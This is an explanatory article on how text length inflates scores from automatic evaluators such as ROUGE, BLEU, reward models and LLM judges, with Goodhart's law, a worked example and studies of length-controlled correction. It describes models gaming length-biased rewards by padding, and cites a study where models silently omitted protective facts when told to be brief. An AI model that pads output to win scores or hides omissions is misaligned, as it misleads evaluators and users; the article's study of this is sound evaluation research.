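# Text length as a proxy for quality in automated evaluation, and how it is gamed

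## Why length predicts quality until someone aims at it

A length proxy uses a text's length, openly or inside another score, as a stand-in for the text's quality. Few people who evaluate text generators (programs that write summaries, translations, essays or answers to questions) adopt one deliberately. They usually get it as part of an automatic scorer, a program that marks outputs, which they use because human readers are slow and expensive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needed about 242 hours from practising lawyers, which it valued at about $48,500, to judge outputs for 30 legal tasks. In most collections of text, longer pieces are better on average. A scorer that relies on length will therefore agree fairly well with careful readers, and whoever built it may never notice the dependence. The proxy becomes less reliable once developers try to raise the score, directly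 or through a training procedure, because adding words is much easier than improving quality.

### Three kinds of automatic scorer

The oldest kind still in wide use is the overlap metric, which counts the words or word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, starts from the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from 2004 and best known in summarisation, originally measured the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. If the reference has ten words and the output contains seven of them, this version of ROUGE gives 0.7, and adding more words to the output can't lower the score. Extra words that don't match the reference do lower BLEU's fraction. Because this favours short outputs, BLEU includes a separate penalty for outputs that are too short.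 Researchers also tried training systems to maximise overlap metrics, and Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that these systems wrote disfluent text with high scores.

A trained scorer is a model fitted to human ratings or synthetic labels. Automatic essay graders and reward models are both examples. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual fitting method, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73. Developers then use r as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts a language model towards the kinds of answers that scored well. The fitting data include the choices but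 not the reasons for them. If people mostly chose the longer answer, for whatever reason, length helps to predict their choices, and the fitted model will reflect that.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate a text or choose the better of two, often using a rubric, which is a checklist of points a good answer should contain. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had physicians break each expected answer into separate criteria and used an LLM grader to decide whether a response met each one. On 1,296 such decisions, the grader reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.930 against the majority vote of three physicians, slightly above the 0.904 that individual physicians averaged against their colleagues. Even raters who agree this closely can share a mistake. Yang and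 colleagues note that they may have converged on surface cues only loosely related to quality, and length is perhaps the most visible of these cues.

A scorer has a length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, if it gives higher marks to the longer (or the shorter) of two texts with equal content. Gehrmann lists this as a known fault of both reward models and LLM judges, which also tend to favor confident-sounding answers and are sensitive to the order of the answers. He also cites work in which the amount of detail in a judge's instructions made little difference to its performance. If that holds generally, judges rely largely on criteria learned in training, and an evaluator cannot count on a line in the prompt to remove the bias.

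### Why longer texts tend to be better

A complete answer usually takes more words than a partial one. A reply to a question about a drug has to cover the dose, the exceptions and what to do if something goes wrong, and a reply that covers only the dose will be shorter and worse. Scoring with a rubric makes the effect almost automatic, since a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by asking two language models for concise, default and detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. The median response grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters for one model and from 824 to 2,519 for the other, and scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale where 1 means every available point. They caution that this slope reflects content as well as length, because a model told to give more detail changes both.

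The relation can also be fairly weak. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search for material and write long reports, found correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.28 between length and rubric score for two agents whose reports averaged more than 6,000 words. Length therefore accounted for only about 4 to 8 per cent of the variation in scores. The benchmark's developers attributed the correlation to coverage, since longer reports met more of the criteria, and did not think it required evaluators to prefer verbosity.

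The writers are a second source of the correlation. Weak systems often produce short, poor work because they find little to say or break off early, while systems with more to offer write more. Length and quality can also rise together within a single model when its instructions change. Yang and colleagues had one model produce legal work at three levels of quality by asking for more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. Length was not one of these six criteria, but it correlated strongly with intended quality. They think the link may be inherent in legal work, where quality often means attention to edge cases and detail.

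Yang and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the lawyers' preference for the better outputs was associated with length. For 300 comparisons, they regenerated the lower-quality output to reverse which of the two was longer, and asked returning lawyers to choose again. Assuming that being longer helps the better output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, they estimated that about 66 per cent of the original preference above chance was associated with length. They decline to call this a bias, and they seem right to. If thoroughness takes words, a lawyer who rewards thoroughness will appear to reward length, and this kind of comparison cannot fully separate the two.

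Differences between strong and weak systems cannot fully explain why longer answers score higher either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same LLM judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. This removes most of the effect of some systems being better than others. On one set of medical questions, doubling the length was still associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. The remaining association could come from fuller coverage, length bias, or both.

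*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) distinguishes an answer's desirability from its information mass, roughly the amount of information it carries, and tests how each affects judged quality. One of its prompts is for a verbose answer full of trivial information and tangential anecdotes. Such text is padding, which adds words and even trivial facts but nothing the reader needs.

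A question also has only so many points worth making, and a competent writer tends to make the important ones first, so each further hundred words should add less than the last. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) offers some indirect support. It collects findings that reward rises with length while the additional words carry real information, and that the curve flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These findings are about reward models' scores. The benefit to readers may flatten earlier or later, and it can fall rather than just level off, because padding takes time to read and makes the answer harder to find.

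### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people or algorithms aim at it. It comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, where he helped estimate how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, and the Bank took this as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on lending and controlling money through interest rates alone. In 1972 and 1973, lending and the broad money supply grew far faster than the relation predicted. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes this largely to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits with much more attractive interest rates and so changed the behaviour that the statistics had recorded.

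Similar relations broke down in most developed countries at about that time, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the relation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart turned this into a joking footnote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. In the usual text, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997, online 2009), a paper about audit in British universities.

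Steele (1999) argues in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and rejects the reading, which people sometimes adopt, that it is a warning about flukes. The correlation between length and quality is a regularity of this kind. In an ordinary sample of answers, the writers, human or machine, were trying to answer the question, and length was a by-product of how much they had to say. The correlation is a property of texts produced that way.

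How an evaluator or developer uses the measure then matters a good deal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection among existing states. The causal variant requires an intervention that changes how those states come about, and in the adversarial variant a second party with its own goals produces any of these effects. For text generation, the useful distinction is between selecting among existing outputs and changing how a system produces them.

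Suppose a developer draws ten answers from a system and keeps the longest. The system would have written any of these answers anyway, so the usual link between length and content largely holds. The longest answer will on average be somewhat worse than its length suggests, because selecting for length also selects for whatever else makes answers long. With ten thousand draws, the longest may be text that repeats in a loop, but the damage still depends on what the system already writes.

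A writer with more to say produces a longer answer, but requiring a longer answer, for example with an instruction to write at least 500 words, does not give the writer more to say. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a teacher who raises grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Training can also act directly on length, and far more thoroughly. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a reward that depended on length alone reproduced most of the gain from preference training in chat models.

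### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an answer's true quality is Q = 4L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. The first term represents the gain from covering more of the question. The second represents the reader's loss in time and clarity, which is small at first and then grows quickly. Quality is highest at 200 words. A judge with a length bias gives the answer a score of J = Q + 2L, which adds a bonus of 2 for every hundred words.

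| Length in words | L | True quality Q | Judge's score J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 500 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

An evaluator whose sample runs from 50 to 200 words sees only the first four rows. Length ranks those texts perfectly, and its linear correlation with quality is 0.96. The best straight line through the four points, Q = 1.25 + 1.5L, predicts a quality of 8.75 at 500 words, where the true figure is −5. The gains in quality between rows shrink (1.25, then 0.75, then 0.25), but noisy ratings would hide this. Choosing the longest of these four texts picks the best one, but telling the system to write as much as it can, up to 500 words, produces a text far worse than any of them. Correlation within a sample therefore does not justify optimisation, because optimisation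 leads outside the sample. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this extremal kind of failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that it often comes with little or no warning.

The biased judge also ranks the four short texts perfectly, so a test on that sample could not distinguish between it, a flawless judge and a program that counts words. The differences appear only when a developer tries to maximise the score. Since J = 6L − L², the biased judge's score peaks at 300 words. Between 200 and 300 words, J rises from 8 to 9 while Q falls from 4 to 3, so a developer who watches only J will record progress while losing one point of quality. Raw length has no peak, so a developer who maximises it would keep adding words, and at 1,000 words quality would be −60.

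Optimizing for a partly biased judge therefore does less harm than optimizing for raw length, and the harm depends on the size of the bias. With a bonus of b for every hundred words, the peak moves to L = 2 + b/2, and the loss of quality there is b²/4. Halving the bonus from 2 to 1 cuts the loss from 1 to 0.25, while doubling it from 2 to 4 raises the loss to 4, which leaves no quality at all. The example favors the judge in one respect, because J contains Q exactly and so includes the full harm of excess length. If a judge rewarded useful material but did not penalize padding, its score would never fall as the text got longer.

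El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. The invented curve has the strong form built in, since every word past 200 makes the answer worse.

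The judge can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second system's answers are better by 0.5 at every length, and it writes the ideal 200 words. Its true quality is 4.5 and its score is 8.5. The first system, writing 300 words, has a true quality of 3 but a score of 9, so it wins even though its answers are 1.5 points worse. It would also beat any 200-word rival whose advantage at equal length was smaller than 1. At equal length the judge gets the order right, with scores of 8.5 against 8 at 200 words and 9.5 against 9 at 300. The length-controlled win rate applies this idea by estimating how often a judge would prefer a system's answers if both sides wrote the same amount. Without such a correction, the better system's developer can easily regain first place by having it write 300 words too, which raises its score from 8.5 to 9.5 but lowers its true quality from 4.5 to 3.5.

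## Deciding when a longer text is a better text

The worked example used a formula for quality that set the best length at 200 words, but real answers have no such formula. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much preference for length is legitimate before they can measure a scorer's length bias, and researchers disagree about how much is.

### Two positions on length

One position is that length is a nuisance, and that an ideal scorer would give a text the same mark if its writer made the same points in twice as many words. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee attribute length bias in reward models to "conflating verbosity with quality", and generate pairs of responses designed to separate the two.

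The other position is that readers legitimately want more text for some questions than for others. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect people to prefer a longer answer when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, whereas a direct one is enough when they ask what makes garlic spicy. In a test on human choices between answers to open questions, an ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice 62.2 per cent of the time. Two existing methods that suppress the influence of length lowered this to 59.1 and 57.9 per cent. On pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, they raised the error rate from 19 per cent to 44 and 45 per cent.

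That rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the longer answer had won. A scorer that stops favouring length will almost inevitably do worse on one group and better on the other, as happened here. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence, but it only shows that length helps predict what raters choose. If the raters themselves have a length bias, an unbiased scorer should sometimes disagree with them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes its own way of removing the bias, leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length and notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for a long answer.

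The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first objects to rewarding words that add no content, while the second defends rewarding content that takes more words to express. People on either side could accept the standard in *One Bias After Another* (2026), which is that length should make no difference to the reward when correctness is held fixed. The paper does not ask for "global length neutrality". Its test material is school mathematics, where a writer can shorten or extend a solution without making it wrong. For other tasks, an evaluator has to hold the useful content fixed as well as the correctness, because two reports can both be free of errors while one covers twice as much.

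For a factual question with one answer, treating length as a nuisance is nearly right, because words beyond the answer mostly take up the reader's time. But a reader who commissions a report wants coverage, and a correction that removes everything associated with length will also remove some of the credit for coverage. How much a rubric rewards length depends on the kind of criteria it uses. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a training experiment in which criteria rewarding the presence of some item carried 90.2 per cent of the rubric's weight. Longer responses met more of these criteria, but length made no such difference to criteria that required something to be absent.

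Summaries are the hardest case, because a summary has to be short to be useful, but anything it leaves out may have mattered to some reader.

### What people reward in summaries

Until about 2015, researchers usually compared news summarisers at a fixed length. Neural systems then began producing summaries without a target length, which made both ROUGE scores and human ratings harder to interpret. In a pilot study for *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers rated six systems' summaries of 60 news articles on scales from 1 to 7. The systems' average lengths ranged from 31 to 79 words, and length had a correlation of 0.96 with rated informativeness (how well a summary captured the article's key points).

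The workers also rated verbosity, with higher marks for less verbose summaries. Surprisingly, longer summaries tended to get higher marks (a correlation of 0.73), though with only six systems the correlation is not statistically significant. The question asked how efficiently the summary conveyed the main point, so workers may simply have given higher marks to summaries they liked.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that comparing different systems cannot separate the effect of length from that of skill in choosing content. Their second experiment separates the two better by using one very simple system, which copies complete sentences from the start of the article until it reaches a word limit. A longer summary therefore contains everything in a shorter one. Three workers rated each summary.

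| Word limit | Average length in words | Informativeness | Verbosity (higher = less verbose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.0 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53.4 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75.1 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 92.5 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Informativeness rose at every step, but the gain per ten extra words fell from about 0.27 to 0.16. The verbosity rating fell overall but fluctuated, and Sun and colleagues found no clear pattern in it.

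A study this small can show that people rate more text from the same source as more informative, at least up to about 90 words. That is close to inevitable, since adding a sentence can't remove a key point. The study can't show that readers were better off with the longer summary, because nobody measured reading time or asked the workers to do anything with what they had read. The ratings also depended heavily on the set-up. In the first experiment, summaries made of an article's first three sentences averaged 79 words and scored 3.36 for informativeness. Very similar summaries of 75 words scored 4.94 in the second experiment, where workers had a reference summary to compare against.

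In the pilot, Sun and colleagues divided each system's informativeness rating by the rating that the copying system would get at the same length. The system with the shortest summaries moved from last place to first, and the three-sentence baseline dropped from first to fifth. The division is crude, since a scale that starts at 1 has no true zero and the two sets of ratings came from different set-ups. But an evaluator who credits length and one who discounts it could use the same ratings to recommend nearly opposite systems.

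### Desirability and information mass

The distinction that *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* draws between desirability and information mass is an attempt to separate the part of quality that depends on length from the part that does not. Desirability is the probability that a given judge will accept an answer to a given instruction. It covers correctness, consistency and harmlessness, and by definition it does not depend on length. The measure of information mass is conditional entropy, which in its usual form is

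H(Z|X) = −Σ p(x, z) log p(z|x),

which is the uncertainty about the answer Z that remains once the question X is known. An answer that anyone could predict from the question has none. The paper estimates the quantity with a matrix version of entropy due to John von Neumann, and repeating a text does not increase it. It then assumes that quality is proportional to the sum of desirability and information mass.

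The experiments test whether each part separately affects the win rate. They use AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline system. GPT-4 was the baseline, the judge and the main system under test, so its ordinary answers have a win rate of 50 per cent.

In the first experiment, prompts changed the desirability of GPT-4's answers while keeping their information mass roughly constant. Win rates fell below 50 per cent for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or full of tangents, and for a version that repeated the original answer three times. Prompts for relevant or logical answers raised the win rate above 50 per cent. GPT-4 could therefore recognise blatant padding when judging. Llama3-8B, a much smaller judge, gave the repeated answers a far higher win rate than GPT-4 did, so a weaker judge may reward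 length alone where a stronger one does not.

The second experiment varied the amount of detail. A request for concise answers gave a win rate of 15.96 per cent, and a request for detailed ones gave 65.83. The researchers then combined the two factors in a single prompt that asked for a richly detailed response, relevant and logical throughout. Without further training of either model, this raised GPT-4's win rate from 50.00 to 70.16 per cent and that of the weaker GPT-3.5 from 15.47 to 29.89.

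People largely agreed with the judge, so the judge's own length bias may not explain the jump to 70.16. Twenty-five professionals and researchers from the technology industry compared the same kinds of answers with the baseline's, and preferred the new ones 66.70 per cent of the time for the combined prompt, 61.61 for the detailed one and 10.81 for the concise one. This could mean that the prompt made the answers better, if readers value the information in longer answers, or that the human raters have the same bias as the judge. Votes of this kind cannot settle the matter, because they record which answer people chose and not whether it helped them.

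### Does more information mean more value?

The same paper has data that count against a simple "more is better" reading. Its benchmark AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length, uses GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in five length bands.

| Average length in words | Entropy | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 363.6 | 20.7 |
| 355 | 414.4 | 47.3 |
| 541 | 434.8 | 62.6 |
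| 708 | 447.5 | 71.2 |
| 913 | 456.3 | 67.0 |

Between the last two rows, entropy keeps rising while the win rate falls. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the fall to lower desirability, such as weaker consistency in very long answers. This explanation preserves the sum but contradicts part of the definition, because desirability was supposed to be independent of length. A simpler explanation seems to be that information varies in value and, as noted earlier, later points tend to add less. Entropy does not measure that value. An invented anecdote is new material, so it can raise an answer's entropy as easily as a warning the reader needs.

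The turning point in the table also reflects the judge's preferences, and people may start to prefer the shorter text at a much lower length. In one example from the paper, where the question was whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of well over 500 words, while the human raters preferred a much shorter one.

Even when people prefer the longer text, it may not help them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 179 people saw answers from language models and judged how likely each was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with only a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of how often people gave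 a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The models are old, and explanations can have other uses, such as teaching. But an evaluator who had asked these people how much they trusted the answers would have recorded a benefit from length, even though the longer explanations did not help them judge which answers were correct.

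*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health chatbots, found a similar gap between what people say about long answers and how they read them. Participants tended to say they valued longer, more comprehensive answers, but they were also more likely to scan them for the relevant part and did not always notice the chatbot's questions. That part of the study had 11 participants, so the result is more a reason to check how people read long answers than evidence of how they generally read them.

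Shortening a text can also do harm, and that harm can be more serious. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, listing for each the facts that would change the decision or protect the user. In every model, adding one saved note, that the user "Prefers short, simple answers", raised the share of answers that left out at least one of these facts. The share rose from 4 to 14 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16 to 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Between 78 and 96 per cent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The short format did not force these omissions. When asked where to put a generator, the same Gemini model kept the warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

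### Measuring excess against what a question needs

An evaluator can try to measure length against what each question requires. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) does this with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. Sixty prompts, such as "42" or "help", give the model almost no information and call for only a brief acknowledgement or request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and the other 118 ask for one line of code or a single command.

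For each prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They revised or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. The excess is the number of characters by which a model's answer is longer than the baseline, or zero if it is shorter. The baseline for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", so a 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note on impurities has an excess of 146. The overall index is the average of the median excess in each of the three groups. It doesn't count formatting marks or any separate reasoning text.

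Borisov and colleagues ran 76 model configurations, including the leading chatbots of late 2025. The table gives a selection, in characters of excess text.

| Model | Index | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98 | 27 | 263 | 4 |
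| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the table, had the lowest index of the 76 models. But across the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and index was only 0.21, which is little evidence that chatbots in general were getting wordier. The results for each group of prompts are more informative than the index. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 have almost the same index, but Grok wrote too much about simple facts and GPT-5 wrote too much when the prompt was unclear. Some of the excess is hard to defend on any view of length. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's answer to the prompt "42" included the atomic number of molybdenum and the shirt number of the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

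YapBench does not check whether answers are correct, and the excess cannot go below zero, so a model that returned nothing would get a perfect score. The baselines come from the researchers' own review, not from users, some of whom might have welcomed the Fahrenheit figure. The benchmark also has no prompts on which detail helps, although Borisov and colleagues plan to add some as a control. It covers only tasks where everyone can agree that extra length is a nuisance, so a low index does not show that a model writes enough when a question needs more.

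### Writing down a length policy

An evaluator can make it a rule that a longer text earns extra marks only for content the evaluator listed before seeing any outputs. The policy for a task then needs four entries.

1. The points an answer must contain, and the penalty for leaving one out.
2. The optional points that earn extra credit, and how much each is worth.
3. The length at which extra text starts to cost marks, or a statement that there is no such length.
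4. The rule for ties. Two answers that make the same listed points equally correctly and clearly get the same score, whatever their lengths, unless one of them is over the limit.

The order of the entries matters because an evaluator who starts with a word limit may leave no room for a warning. Cahyono found something similar when models had to simplify their answers. Telling the models not to omit important information restored little of what was missing, while having them list the must-know points first restored more in four of the five models.

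For the earlier question about a drug, the required points would include the dose and the exceptions. How the drug works could be optional, and the limit could be 150 words. For the freezing point of water, the only required point is the number, and the limit might be one sentence. An answer could fit the Fahrenheit figure into that sentence but would get no credit for it. A summary needs the same limit for every system, based on how much time the intended reader has. A report may need no limit, but its rubric should then deduct marks for repetition, irrelevance and unsupported claims.

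Before anyone scores the systems, two people should separately apply the draft policy to a few texts. If they disagree about which passages are padding, the list of points is too vague, and the evaluator should rewrite it or drop the task, as Borisov and colleagues did with their prompts. The evaluator should also publish the policy with the results, including any length adjustment to the scores. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, for example, uses length-adjusted scores to rank models on OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Setting the policy in advance matters most when the evaluator has a stake in the outcome. With ratings like those in the summarisation pilot, a developer who chose the policy afterwards could rank first either the system with the longest summaries or the one with the shortest.

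## Measuring how much of a metric's score length explains

After deciding how a longer text should score, an evaluator needs to find out how the scorer in use actually scores it. Several checks require only existing texts and their scores. Researchers developed these checks on overlap metrics, trained dialogue scorers and essay graders, which are older kinds of scorer that many evaluators still use.

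According to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), by 2010 researchers expected translation papers to report BLEU and summarisation papers to report ROUGE, and the practice has continued. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to record the evaluation methods of 3,334 text-generation papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 81.5 per cent of the translation papers and was also the most common automatic metric in dialogue papers. In 2025, 46 per cent of papers used LLM judges, but only 16 per cent of that year's papers checked a judge against human ratings. Of the 113 healthcare studies reviewed in *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), 74 used ROUGE and 60 used BLEU.

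### How ROUGE and BLEU respond to length

Suppose an output of n words and a reference of r words have m words in common. ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, comes in three forms:

recall = m/r, precision = m/n, F1 = 2m/(n + r).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to the expression given here. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words in the same way.

Adding words to a summary cannot lower its recall, so recall was a safe choice only while every system had to write the same number of words. When that requirement ended, researchers switched to F1. Sun and colleagues trace the switch to a 2016 paper, which argued that F1 can penalise longer summaries, and note that later papers adopted F1 without further discussion.

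F1 penalises added length only when too few of the new words match the reference. If a summary of n words shares m words with a reference of r words, F1 is 2m/(n + r). When the number of added words is a and k of them match, F1 becomes 2(m + k)/(n + a + r). This is higher than before whenever k/a is greater than m/(n + r), which is half the old F1. For example, a 50-word summary that shares 18 words with a 50-word reference has an F1 of 0.36, so new words raise the score if more than 18 per cent of them match. Adding 20 words, only 5 of which match, raises F1 to 0.383. Adding a further 50 words with only 5 matches lowers it to 0.329. A match rate of 18 per cent is easy to reach at first, since words such as "the", "in" and "said" occur in almost any news summary.

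Sun and colleagues observed this pattern in a large collection of news articles. They ran four summarisers at a range of lengths, from 50 to 300 words for the three simplest, one of which picked whole sentences from the article at random. Recall kept rising with length, even for the random system, while precision fell. F1 rose steeply and then declined gradually, and beyond 100 words no system scored better than it had with a shorter summary. Below 100 words the curves for different systems overlap and cross, so a difference in length could account for a difference in score. All 16 systems they then compared averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which F1 still tends to rise with length.

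Length can also affect scores that don't depend on word matching. Sun and colleagues also compared summaries with references using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With all five kinds of embedding, the similarity between the opening of an article and the reference summary rose as the opening was lengthened to about 100 words, then levelled off or fell slightly. Some of that rise is probably deserved, because a longer extract contains more of the article.

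BLEU is based on precision, so it would otherwise favour short outputs. Its brevity penalty offsets this by multiplying the score by e^(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is less than the reference's length r. For example, a 40-word output scored against a 50-word reference keeps about 78 per cent of its score. An output longer than the reference gets no brevity penalty, although its precision will usually be lower.

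The brevity penalty treats the reference's length as the right length. This is a fair assumption in translation, where the source text largely determines how much there is to say. Sun and colleagues considered a similar penalty for summaries longer or shorter than the reference but decided against it, because it would assume that the reference has the ideal length. The reference's writer may have preferred short summaries.

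### Comparing with a random system of equal length

Sun and colleagues instead measured the effect of length alone. For each system, they estimated the F1 that the random system would get with summaries of the same average length, then divided the system's F1 by that estimate. A result of 1.30 means the system scores 30 per cent higher than random selection at that length. The table gives results for five of the 16 systems.

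| System | Average length in words | F1 | F1 of random system | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural extracts, compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| TextRank, limit of 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
| TextRank, limit of 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
| Neural extracts, uncompressed | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |

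TextRank is an older method that selects the sentences most similar to the rest of the article. Its 70-word version scores 0.018 higher on raw F1 than its 50-word version, but the random system gains more, 0.029, from the same increase in length. After normalisation, TextRank's shorter version scores clearly higher.

The neural extracts matter more for research because they come from a single project that tested whether compressing the selected sentences helps. On raw F1, the compressed version ranks near the bottom of the 16 systems and the uncompressed one ranks third, so compression appears to do serious damage. After normalising for length, the compressed version rises to third and the uncompressed one falls to sixth. The simple baseline of an article's first three sentences, which many neural systems had failed to beat, drops from fourth to eleventh. Length does not explain every lead,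 since two versions of the Bottom-Up system, which wrote about 54 words, held the top two places both before and after normalisation.

Dividing by the random score favors systems with short outputs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a large percentage gain over random selection is easier to achieve when the random summaries are short and poor. Subtracting the random score instead still leaves TextRank's shorter version ahead, by 0.086 to 0.075, but cuts the lead of the compressed extracts over the uncompressed ones to 0.117 against 0.113. Compression therefore seems to do little or no harm, but whether it appears to be a clear improvement depends on whether the random score is divided out or subtracted.

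Either way, the correction also removes some credit for coverage, since a longer random selection of sentences tells the reader more about the article. The normalised score therefore measures how well a system chooses content for the length it uses. An evaluator still needs a length policy to decide whether 43 or 82 words would serve the reader better.

### Shuffling summaries among articles

An evaluator can separate length bias from a justified preference for detail by scoring summaries against references for the wrong articles. *Length Does Matter* (Guo and Vosoughi, 2023) did this by randomly reassigning summaries written by three neural models, so that a summary of a football match might be scored against the reference for an article about a court case. A long summary of the wrong article is no more useful than a short one, so a metric that still scores the long one higher is biased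 toward length.

They tested 14 metrics on three datasets of news articles, WikiHow instructions and Reddit posts. Long articles tend to have both long references and long summaries, so they first controlled for article and reference length. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each score would change if a summary moved up ten percentiles in length. The table gives this change for five of the metrics, in points on a 0–100 scale, averaged over the three models.

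| Metric | News, original | News, shuffled | WikiHow, original | WikiHow, shuffled | Reddit, original | Reddit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 1.33 | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | −0.42 | 0.26 | −1.05 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

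For ROUGE-1 on news, almost two thirds of the length effect remains when the summary belongs to a different article. When these mismatched summaries are divided into tenths by length, the score rises by 0.46 points with each of the nine steps from the shortest tenth to the longest, a gain of about 4 points for text with no relevant content. The metric chrF, which matches short sequences of letters, behaves similarly. Unrelated texts always share some words and letter sequences, and a longer text shares more of them.

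On news, the length effect in ROUGE-2 and BLEU nearly disappears after shuffling, because unrelated texts rarely share a pair or longer run of words. Most of the original rise must therefore have come from something in the match between summary and article. On WikiHow, both scores still rise with length after shuffling, perhaps because instructions repeat more stock phrases. An evaluator cannot assume that a metric that passes this test on one kind of text will pass it on another.

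BERTScore, which compares words using embeddings that depend on context, was the only one of the 14 metrics that never rose with length after the pairs were shuffled. Guo and Vosoughi suggest that the meaning of a longer text becomes diluted. With the original pairs, BERTScore rose slightly with length on news and WikiHow. A fairly strong bias toward short text was probably offsetting the gain from better coverage, so those figures alone could make the metric look nearly neutral to length.

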